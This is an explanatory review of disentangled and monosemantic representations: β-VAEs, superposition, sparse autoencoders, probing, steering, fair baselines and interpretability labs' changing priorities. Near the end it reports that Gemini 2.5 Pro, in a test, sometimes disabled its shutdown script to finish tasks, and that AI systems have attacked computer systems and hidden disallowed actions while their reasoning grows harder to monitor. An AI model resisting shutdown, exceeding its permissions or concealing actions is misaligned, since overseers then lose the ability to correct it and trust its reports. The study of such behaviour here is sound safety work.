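# The practical usefulness of disentangled and monosemantic representations

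## Disentangled and monosemantic representations, and how their usefulness is tested

A neural network turns each input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers at each layer. These numbers are called activations, and each list is a representation of the input. Ordinary training does not make any single number correspond to something a person would recognise. For example, a network may spread an object's colour over hundreds of numbers, each of which also encodes part of the object's shape.

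Disentanglement research, which developed mainly around image models, aims to give each independent property of the data its own coordinate. Monosemanticity research, mostly on language models, aims to learn features that each have a single meaning. Researchers in both areas have hoped that separated representations would make other tasks easier, such as learning from few examples, detecting a concept or changing a model's behaviour.

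The vocabularies of disentanglement and monosemanticity have partly merged. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, defines disentanglement as converting a signal with several meanings into components with one meaning each. The older, narrower usage is worth keeping because the two research programmes start from different assumptions and have mostly been tested with different experiments.

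### Disentangled representations

A disentangled representation gives each factor of variation its own coordinate or small group of coordinates. Factors of variation are the independent properties that generate the data. For example, if every picture in a dataset shows one object on a black background, the factors might be the object's shape, colour and horizontal position. Moving a red square to the right then changes only the position coordinate. In an entangled representation, the same move changes all the coordinates, and anyone who wants the position has to work out how to combine them.

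*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) describes a disentangled representation as one in which each latent, or individual coordinate, is sensitive to changes in one factor and relatively unaffected by changes in the others. This is more an intuition than a formal definition. The field has not agreed on a formal definition and uses several competing disentanglement scores.

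The β-VAE is a widely used method for learning such representations without labels. It modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder maps an image $x$ to a probability distribution over short codes $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from a code drawn from that distribution. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

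In the first term, $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes and $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the original image. This term is high when reconstructions are good. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed reference $p(z)$, usually an independent bell curve of unit width in each coordinate. If the encoder gave every image this reference distribution, the divergence would be zero and the code would carry no information about the image. The second term therefore penalizes information in the code, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 1$ the formula is the ordinary VAE; a β-VAE usually has a larger value.

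Burgess and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why penalizing information should separate factors. Factors differ in how much they help reconstruction. A position error of a few pixels ruins the match, while a small error in rotation does little harm. Each factor therefore needs a different precision, and the encoder can set precision only for individual coordinates, which favours a separate coordinate for each factor. To test part of this, they gave a simplified model the true factors of some simple white shapes and slowly raised the amount of information it could encode. At 3.1 nats (a unit of information), the reconstructions captured only position. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. In a separate demonstration with a blob that moved in two directions, an ordinary VAE spread the two position factors over four latents, while a β-VAE with $\beta = 150$ used two.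 The penalty often makes reconstruction poorer, since less information gets through.

No method can guarantee this outcome from unlabelled data alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any set of independent factors there are infinitely many ways to scramble them completely while leaving the distribution of the data unchanged, so a method needs further assumptions about both the model and the data. (With two bell-curve factors of equal width, a 45-degree rotation is enough.)

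### Superposition and monosemantic features

Research on monosemanticity usually starts with a trained network. Some neurons in such networks represent a single concept, but in language models many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

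A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using very small networks trained on synthetic data. When each concept was rare, the networks stored extra concepts, which interfered somewhat with one another. For three equally important and equally rare concepts in two dimensions, the best arrangement places them at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

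That case is small enough to work by hand. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must store three concepts, with these directions:

- French: $(1,\ 0)$
- poetry: $(-0.5,\ 0.87)$
- arithmetic: $(-0.5,\ -0.87)$

A French text produces the activation $(1, 0)$. We read off a concept by multiplying the activation by the concept's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. The readings are 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. A ReLU, a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. A French poem produces the sum of two directions, $(0.5, 0.87)$, and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both concepts show up at half strength. A French poem about arithmetic produces $(0, 0)$, the same activation as a text with none of the three concepts.

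The scheme is tolerable because such collisions are rare. If each of the three concepts occurs independently in one text in a hundred, two or more occur together in about three texts in ten thousand. But the individual neurons are hard to interpret. For example, the first neuron's activation rises for French and falls for both poetry and arithmetic. Each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and a researcher who doesn't know these directions in advance has to find them.

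The standard tool for the search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide network with two layers, an encoder and a decoder, trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units at a time. Each unit is again called a latent. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the encoder computes the strength of latent $i$ from the activation $x$:

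$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\big)$$

The decoder adds up the latents' directions $W^{dec}_i$, weighted by those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Training minimises, on average over many activations,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{dec}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which has weight $\lambda$ and grows with the total strength of the active latents. Each latent's strength is multiplied by $\|W^{dec}_i\|$, the length of its direction. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty without changing anything else, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

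In the toy example, an SAE whose latents point along the three concept directions can reconstruct a poetry activation with one latent at strength 1. A second SAE, with latents pointing left, right, up and down, can reconstruct it just as well, but it needs two latents at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a total of 1.37. The two SAEs have the same reconstruction error, but the penalty favours the concept directions on texts that contain only poetry or only arithmetic. On a purely French text the penalties are equal, since each SAE has a latent that points right. The second SAE has a lower penalty only on texts that combine exactly two of the concepts. Such texts are rare, so the concept directions have the lower penalty over many texts.

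Real SAEs are much larger. Bricken and colleagues focused on one that expanded 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

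Bricken and colleagues tried training a language model to have monosemantic neurons from the start, and concluded that the approach was not viable. They give a small example in which one on-off neuron has to help predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. If the neuron fires for only one case, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two unrelated cases, the loss falls to about 0.7, so the polysemantic neuron predicts better even without superposition.

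A monosemantic feature is a learned feature that responds to one human-understandable concept and to little else. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fits this definition well, since its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The definition requires the concept to be present when the latent is active, but does not require the latent to be active whenever the concept is present. A useful detector needs both properties. Templeton and colleagues had more difficulty measuring the second, which a latent can lack because of flaws such as feature absorption, where a more specific latent fires in its place.

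### Where the two goals differ

Disentanglement concerns the factors that generated the data, while monosemanticity concerns the concepts a trained model uses, which may be different. A language model might have a feature for a quirk of web formatting that no one would list as a cause of the text, and might lack a feature for something a user cares about. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between disentanglement researchers, who usually learn a representation from scratch, and interpretability researchers, who try to simplify a large existing network.

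Disentangled and monosemantic representations also differ in how many features they are expected to have. Elhage and colleagues point out that disentanglement research often assumes that a few important variables, such as an object's orientation, explain the data. They ask what happens if a great many rare features, each unimportant alone, matter a lot together. A ten-coordinate code has no room for that many features, but an SAE with millions of latents does, provided that only a few are active at once.

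Recent theory treats these as separate problems. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) studied networks trained to classify labelled data. They proved that, under their model of the data, the best solution assigns one factor to each neuron if the network has exactly as many neurons as factors, non-negative activations and a pressure to keep those activations small. With fewer neurons than factors, the individual factors can be recovered if they are sparse and the labels depend on them only through a suitable compressed summary, but a second step, like the one an SAE performs, must then unpack the result. Nobody has a list of the true factors behind a large language model, so it is hard to know how closely either set of conditions holds there.

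A representation can also be fairly close to monosemantic without having one coordinate per factor. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with four known properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and examined SAE latents on them. Most latents were informative about only one property, but each property was spread over several latents, and a classifier's performance generally levelled off only when it used about ten of them.

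### Probes, scores and steering

Most tests of usefulness rely on a few tools. The simplest is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained with labels on a model's raw activations. For example, training on texts labeled as French or not French finds one weight per activation coordinate, and the weighted sum of the coordinates is the score for "French". An SAE probe is trained the same way on SAE latents, often only the $k$ most relevant ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) computes each latent's average strength on the positive and on the negative training examples, then keeps the $k$ latents with the largest gap, where $k$ is usually 16 or 128. Researchers hope that the classifier will have less to learn if a few latents already represent the concept.

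AUROC, the usual score for such classifiers, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a classifier for French gives two French texts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-French texts scores of 0.6 and 0.1. It ranks the French text higher in three of the four French/non-French pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. This makes it convenient for comparing methods, but a good AUROC does not by itself determine how many false alarms a deployed detector would produce.

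An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, trained probes on English texts and tested them on translations. In another test, they replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Such tests can show whether a classifier scores well only by relying on an accidental pattern in its training set, such as a difference in punctuation between the two classes.

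Steering means changing a model's output by altering its internal activations while it runs. With an SAE, the usual method is to clamp a latent, that is, to fix its strength at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps:

1. Encode the activation $x$ into latents, decode them, and keep the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
2. Set the chosen latent to the value $\alpha$ and leave the other latents as they were.
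3. Decode again, add $e$ back, and pass the result to the rest of the model.

Because the decoder is linear, clamping a latent to $\alpha$ adds the latent's direction, multiplied by $\alpha$ minus the latent's original strength, to the activation. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

The toy example suggests why steering one concept can weaken another even when all three directions are correct. Clamping "poetry" to 1 on a French text moves the activation from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0.87)$, which lowers the reading for French from 1 to 0.5.

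### What makes a downstream test fair

Reconstruction error and sparsity are poor evidence of usefulness because SAE training optimises them. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. Researchers therefore turn to downstream tasks, where success can be measured without reference to how interpretable the representation is. The result means little without a baseline, the simpler or standard method that the new one has to beat.

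Both sides should have the same data, which means more than equal numbers of labelled training examples. In a large study, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) could not pick out the well-disentangled models without access to the true factors. An experimenter who uses those factors to choose a model is using labels, and the baseline should be allowed as many. SAEs also use a large amount of unlabelled data. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on eight billion unlabelled activations, which a linear probe does not use. Templeton and colleagues argue that this training is done only once and yields millions of features. That seems reasonable for someone who can download a finished SAE, but less so for someone who has to train one to detect a single concept.

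Tuning effort can also decide a comparison, because the method whose settings get more attempts tends to look better. The 2019 disentanglement study is a good model because it used the same network architecture, optimiser and batch size for every method, and tried each with six strengths of its own penalty and 50 random starting points per data set. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each type of probe. To avoid the subtler error of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data, they used separate validation data to select the best method from a toolbox, first without SAE probes and then with them, and compared the test scores of the two selections. For steering, Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the clamping strength $\alpha$ separately for each latent, whereas an earlier benchmark had used one value for all.

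A method can still lose a fair test for reasons that have little to do with its goal. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even if we had a model's "true" features, they might give only a mild advantage over ordinary probes. A loss on one task is evidence about that task and the particular SAEs tested.

Comparisons probably go wrong most often by using a weak baseline. Templeton and colleagues compared their latents with directions obtained by subtracting the activations on a few negative examples from those on a few positive ones. The latents were easier to interpret and usually better for steering, but subtraction over a few examples is a weak baseline, and the researchers limited their conclusion to cases where examples are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the standard baseline probes on 2.2% of data sets when both read only the last token of a text. When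 the SAE probes could use every token, they beat the last-token baseline on 19.6% of data sets. That share fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the baseline a comparable upgrade, using a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

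## Three views of what separated features are good for

Researchers who agree on what a fair test looks like can still expect different results from it. Some expect a classifier built on separated features to need less data and to ignore misleading cues. Others think a classifier trained with labels gains little from separation, as long as the information it needs is easy to extract. A more recent view is that separated features are mainly useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. The last two views are compatible, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team now holds something close to both.

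### Separation as a helpful bias

The most optimistic view is that separated features give a classifier a good inductive bias. Many rules usually fit a small training set equally well, and a learning method's inductive bias determines which of them it selects.

Suppose we train a classifier to recognise squares from twenty labelled pictures in which the squares happen to be slightly brighter, smaller and further left than the other objects. A classifier that uses every coordinate of the representation can combine these accidental differences and fit the training set without depending much on shape. But if shape has its own coordinate, we can restrict the classifier to a single coordinate. None of the accidental differences is strong enough to sort the pictures alone, so the classifier has to use shape. It also has less to learn, because with a ten-coordinate representation it only has to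 pick one coordinate and set a threshold, while a classifier on an entangled representation has to estimate ten weights. Disentanglement researchers hoped for both benefits in image tasks.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at DeepMind applied the argument to language models. They expected ordinary linear probes to do better than probes on SAE latents when the data resembled the training set, because linear probes learn from labels and SAEs do not. On shifted data, they thought the SAE probes might do better. If the latents approximate the features that the model itself uses, a probe on a few latents should pick up only the concepts that matter most for the task. A dense probe, which puts weight on every coordinate, can more easily pick up subtle accidental patterns. The team made this prediction only for "sufficiently good" SAEs. When they tested it on harmful requests, the linear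 probes generalised better, and the team became less confident in the argument itself.

Some reasons for doubt would remain even if the SAEs were better. Restricting a classifier to a few features protects it against many weak spurious cues, but not against a strong one. Smith and colleagues noticed that their harmful and harmless prompts came from data sets with different formatting, including whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A latent for closing brackets could be perfectly monosemantic, and a one-latent classifier might well rely on it. Such a classifier will also miss any disguised request that fails to activate its latent, whereas a dense probe that draws on hundreds of weak indicators may still catch the request.

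### Accessible information is enough

The case for simple baselines starts from a piece of algebra. Let $z$ be a separated representation and let $A$ be an invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo. Mixing the coordinates gives an entangled representation $x = Az$. A linear classifier on $z$ answers yes when $w \cdot z + b > 0$, for some weights $w$ and some constant $b$. Now give a classifier on $x$ the weights $v = (A^{-1})^{\top} w$. Its score is

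$$v \cdot x + b = w^{\top} A^{-1} A z + b = w \cdot z + b$$

which is the same score on every input. The step also works in reverse, because any weights $v$ on $x$ correspond to the weights $A^{\top} v$ on $z$. Mixing therefore leaves the set of available linear classifiers unchanged, and the best classifier in the set is just as accurate.

For example, suppose a code has one coordinate for an object's size and one for its brightness, and mixing replaces them with their sum and difference. The rule "size is above 0.5" becomes "the two mixed coordinates add up to more than 1". An object of size 0.7 and brightness 0.2 has the mixed coordinates 0.9 and 0.5, which add up to 1.4, so it still counts as large under the new rule.

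Some representations are still better than others. The pixels of a photograph contain the information that it shows a dog, but no linear rule on the pixels can extract it reliably. A large network turns pixels or words into activations that a linear probe can read. Labels are then enough to train the probe to find the right direction, which doesn't have to coincide with a coordinate.

The algebra does not quite apply to SAEs, since an SAE is not an invertible linear map and can lose information. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) say that SAE probes perform worse than linear probes because the SAE's reconstruction contains less information about a token than the original activation.

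An SAE can also make information easier to read, because its encoder includes a ReLU. In the earlier toy example, where two neurons store French, poetry and arithmetic, texts with exactly one of the concepts produce activations at the corners of a triangle, and texts with none produce an activation at its centre. No straight line separates the centre from all three corners, so no linear probe on the two neurons can detect "at least one of these concepts". If an SAE has a latent for each concept, a linear probe on the latents can use the rule "the three strengths add up to more than 0.5", which works for all four kinds of text. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether an SAE helps a classifier that has labels.

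### When the choice of coordinates matters

Even when two representations allow the same set of linear classifiers, a learning algorithm may find a good one from fewer training examples in one representation than in the other. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) worked out when this happens for problems in which only a few of many input features are relevant.

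Ng studied logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, with two penalties on large weights. These penalties make the classifier less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights, and L1 regularisation the sum of their absolute values. Suppose the correct rule puts a weight of 1 on a single coordinate. If we rotate the data by 45 degrees, the equivalent rule puts a weight of about 0.71 on each of two coordinates. The squares still add up to 1, so the L2 penalty stays the same, but the absolute values add up to 1.41, so the L1 penalty rises. L1 regularisation therefore favours rules that depend on few coordinates, which helps if those coordinates match the relevant features.

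A learning method is rotation-invariant if rotating all of its inputs, in training and in testing, leaves its predictions unchanged. Logistic regression with L2 regularisation has this property. So do support vector machines of most kinds, and neural networks trained from suitably symmetric random starting weights. Logistic regression with L1 regularisation does not have it, and neither do most methods that select a subset of features before training. (The property concerns rotations only. A mixing that also stretches some directions can change what an L2-regularised classifier learns.)

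Ng proved a favourable result for L1 regularisation and an unfavourable one for every rotation-invariant method. Let $n$ be the total number of features, and suppose that some good classifier uses only $r$ of them, with weights no larger than $K$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of that classifier's average prediction loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$, L1-regularised logistic regression needs a number of examples on the order of

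$$(\log n)\cdot \text{poly}\big(r,\ K,\ 1/\varepsilon,\ \log(1/\delta)\big)$$

where "poly" stands for some polynomial. Irrelevant features therefore cost very little. For any rotation-invariant method, on the other hand, there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether one feature exceeds a threshold, and the method still needs a number of examples at least proportional to $n$.

The theorems give growth rates and leave the constants open. To see what the rates imply, suppose that both kinds of method need 100 examples when there are 1,000 features, and that their needs then grow exactly in line with $\log n$ and $n$:

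| Number of features | Examples needed with L1 regularisation | Examples needed by a rotation-invariant method, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 133 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 167 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 100,000 |

Ng's simulations show a similar contrast. With 100 labelled examples and one relevant feature, the error under L1 regularisation stayed low as the total number of features rose to 1,000. Under L2 regularisation it climbed quickly towards 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. L1 regularisation also performed better when three features were relevant, and when all features were relevant but each had half the weight of the one before.

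These results are good support for the idea that separation reduces the need for labels. An SAE probe that first selects the $k$ most relevant latents is not rotation-invariant, so it can benefit. However, the table exaggerates the likely gain, because a linear probe on raw activations uses far fewer than a million coordinates. On the table's assumptions, an SAE with 34 million latents would need about 250 examples with L1 regularisation, while a rotation-invariant probe on a raw activation with 4,000 coordinates would need about 400. Neither number is a forecast, because the starting figure of 100 was arbitrary, but they suggest that an advantage could be real and still fairly small.

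The number of examples that L1 regularisation needs grows only with the logarithm of $n$, but it can grow much faster with $r$, so a concept spread over many latents loses some of the benefit. The linear growth for rotation-invariant methods is a worst case. Ng notes that support vector machines can do well with a huge number of features if the gap between the two classes is wide compared with the overall spread of the data. This may be true of concepts that a language model represents strongly, and an ordinary probe would then need few examples. Both theorems also assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so they support the hope of learning from fewer labels but not the hope that separated features will help a classifier ignore misleading cues when the data shift.

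### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng and colleagues focus instead on whether the user knows the concept in advance. SAEs have lost to baselines in tasks where the concept is an input, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs or making a model's answers less sycophantic. They have done well in tasks where the concept is an output, such as finding which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it, or which concepts a model represents while it does addition. A concept can be "unknown" in this sense and still be familiar. For instance, a researcher knows what surprise is but may not know beforehand that surprising headlines attract clicks.

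They attribute the difference to the many good alternatives to SAEs that exist when the concept is already known. A researcher with labelled examples can train a probe, and one who wants a chatbot to discuss a topic can ask it to, since developers train chatbots to follow instructions. These methods are less suited to listing candidates when nobody has named the concept. An SAE provides a list of latents that is long enough to be expressive and short enough to search for those that meet some criterion.

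Flaws in latents also matter less for discovery than for detection. Suppose a latent for questions fires on only 60% of the headlines that contain a question. It would miss the other 40% as a detector, but it may still be good enough as a source of ideas. A researcher who reads its strongest examples can guess the concept, label every headline for questions directly, and check whether questions attract clicks. Peng and colleagues point out that the researcher no longer needs the latent's activations at that stage.

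This check is essential when the list is long. Even if none of 4,096 latents were really connected with clicks, a screen at the 1% significance level would still flag about 41 of them on average.

Peng and colleagues discuss two of the argument's weak points. Someone could accept the distinction but reply that the most important problems, such as steering a model, involve known concepts. Someone else could object that the distinction is too sharp, since SAEs may also prove useful for known concepts. Peng and colleagues have moved toward the second position. In their 2025 title, they told researchers not to use SAEs to act on known concepts. The version published in 2026 omits those words and mentions increasingly positive results from that use.

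To support the case for discovery, an SAE also has to find something that other methods would miss, or find it with less effort. Smith and colleagues used SAE probes to quickly find the formatting differences in their data, which they then removed. But they thought they could plausibly have found the differences without SAEs, given more time, and they cite Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that simpler methods can be about as effective for this purpose.

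### How two laboratories changed course

DeepMind's team had invested heavily in SAEs before it tested them on harmful requests. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deceptive models, they should already enable something that simpler methods did not. The team found the result on harmful requests disheartening, but that result would not have changed its priorities on its own. Other groups had also reported negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). SAEs clearly beat baselines in only a few cases, mostly in niche settings or on simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text).

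In March 2025 the team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and speculated that the field as a whole had over-invested in SAEs. It still planned to use them for tasks such as exploring mysterious failures in models. It also acknowledged that it is extremely hard to tell a fixable flaw from a fundamental one, so the performance of current SAEs is limited evidence about future ones.

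In December 2025 the team described a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They had moved away from trying to almost completely reverse-engineer networks. They now start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. They regretted spending much of 2024 measuring SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, which taught them little about what SAEs could do.

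One of their examples shows that simple methods can be enough, without examining a model's activations. In a test environment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

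Nanda and colleagues concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but that a researcher who already knows what to study does better by building a data set for it.

Anthropic changed direction a year later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that it might be possible to understand the inner workings of AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. Its interpretability team had long pursued a similar goal by decomposing networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new research that describes model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

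Lindsey's reasons are mostly about how current models behave. Developers have relied on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning to catch problems, and this may be getting less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. People investigating such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which aspects of the situation drove its decision.

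Lindsey also gives a technical reason, which is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such translation method, the natural language autoencoder. Anthropic's decision does not simply favor linear probes, because several of the questions Lindsey lists are about discovering what happened inside a model, and investigators often cannot name the relevant concept in advance.

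### The continuing case for full understanding

One reader of DeepMind's post objected to the turn towards near-term tasks, arguing that important scientific advances often come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories before the theories existed. Nanda and colleagues agree that this might be true and want some researchers to keep working that way. But they think curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it, so their claim is about what the next researcher should work on.

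The boldest recent defence of the ambitious programme is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. It rejects the usual argument for SAEs, claiming that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can study a network's own neurons directly. Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer contained almost no interpretable neurons when researchers first studied it. Cammarata attributes this to the model's architecture and to weak tools. In that layer, 99–100% of neurons became easy to interpret after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data.

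In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (apparently each neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated responses turn out to be connected. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

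*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, likewise concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and describable in a few words. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, highlights the paper's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

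If this is right, researchers could have fairly monosemantic features without training an SAE or accepting its reconstruction error. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. They also measure how well people can describe neurons, not whether a classifier on those neurons needs fewer labels or performs better on shifted data.

### Where the views part

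Some of the disagreement disappears once we specify the task. The number of labels matters most. Without labels, nobody can train a linear probe, so a method that lists candidate concepts is clearly useful. With thousands of labels, the advantage that Ng proved for sparse rules probably matters little. The optimistic view of separation is most likely to hold between these extremes, for instance when a developer has a few dozen examples of a rare kind of misbehaviour.

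It also matters whether the concept corresponds to a single feature. Smith and colleagues offer two explanations for why SAEs did badly at detecting harmful intent. The model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case the SAE was working as intended and the linear probe succeeded by combining many other concepts. Or the model may represent it as a basic concept that the SAE failed to learn. Better SAEs would help only in the second case. The existing results do not show which explanation is correct, and the answer may differ between concepts.

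The size of the shift between training and test data is another source of disagreement. An ordinary probe still does well under a small shift, which leaves little room for separated features to be more robust. A large shift may make accidental cues unreliable, but it may also make the latents unreliable if the SAE's training data contained nothing similar to the test data.

The baselines will also keep changing, because prompting gets stronger as language models improve. This applies both to detecting concepts that people have already named and to reading a data set and suggesting new ones. An SAE that beats today's alternatives at discovering concepts could therefore lose to a later model that reads the same texts.

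## Learning from fewer labelled examples

Researchers first used pictures of simple objects, most of them computer-generated, to test whether models can learn from fewer labelled examples when their representations are disentangled. They know every factor of variation in these pictures exactly, so they can measure how well a representation separates the factors and produce as many labelled examples as they need. Two large studies from 2019 reached different conclusions, partly because they used different tasks.

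### Recovering the factors themselves

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using the β-VAE and five related methods, and rated each model with six disentanglement scores. They then trained two types of classifier, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, to recover the true factors, such as an object's shape, from each representation. Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built from thresholds on single coordinates.

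On variants of dSprites, a data set of simple flat shapes, the more disentangled models tended to allow higher accuracy. The same was true to some degree on Shapes3D, which shows three-dimensional objects in a coloured room, but not on the other data sets. Higher accuracy is not the same as needing fewer labels, however, so the researchers also computed a statistical-efficiency score:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{average accuracy with 100 labelled examples}}{\text{average accuracy with 10,000 labelled examples}}$$

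A score near 1 means that a classifier loses little by training on 100 examples. Higher disentanglement did not reliably raise the score.

The score has a weakness, which two invented models make clear:

| | Accuracy with 100 examples | Accuracy with 10,000 examples | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 90% | 0.80 |
| Model B | 38% | 40% | 0.95 |

Model A is the better choice for anyone with 100 labels because it is almost twice as accurate, even though model B has the better score. Model B scores higher because its representation contains so little information about the factors that more labels hardly help. A representation with no information would score about 1, because a classifier would be guessing however many labels it had. The score can also stay the same when accuracy improves. If better separation raised model A's accuracy by eight percentage points to 80% with 100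 labels, and to 100% with more labels, its score would still be 0.80.

In the longer 2020 version of the study, Locatello and colleagues found some models resembling model B. On a data set with patches of Munch's *The Scream* as backgrounds, these models scored high on efficiency because their accuracy was low with either number of labels.

The longer version also reports an exception to the negative result. On Shapes3D, boosted trees trained on 100 examples were more accurate when the representation was more disentangled, and efficiency rose with two of the disentanglement scores. Logistic regression did not show this pattern. The benefit may depend on the classifier, since a tree splits on one coordinate at a time and so gains more when single coordinates match factors.

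The researchers advise caution because their models did not reliably produce disentangled representations. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Much of the study therefore compared partly entangled models with one another, and the researchers note that models trained with some supervision might give different results.

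Learning a disentangled representation with supervision also requires labels. In a doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) reports that labels for 0.01–0.5% of a data set are enough to train and identify disentangled models. For 500,000 images, that is 50 to 2,500 labels. A user who wants to solve one task with 100 labels could easily need more than that to get the representation, so the approach makes more sense when many tasks will share it.

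### Solving visual puzzles

In the more encouraging study, *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) used a harder task. They created puzzles similar to those in some IQ tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver chooses the missing picture from six candidates. Within each row, one, two or three factors stay constant. For instance, the objects in the first row may all be red and those in the second row all blue. If the two pictures in the last row show green objects, the answer must show green objects too. The wrong candidates break the rule, which a solver can detect only by comparing pictures.

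The team trained 360 encoders on two data sets, then trained ten puzzle-solving networks on each encoder's representations, 3,600 in total. Early in training, the solvers with more disentangled representations were clearly more accurate, and disentanglement predicted accuracy much better than reconstruction error did. After 100,000 training steps, disentanglement no longer correlated strongly with accuracy, while reconstruction error correlated much more strongly than before and had become the better predictor. The researchers' explanation is that a network with enough examples can learn to use entangled coordinates but cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded.

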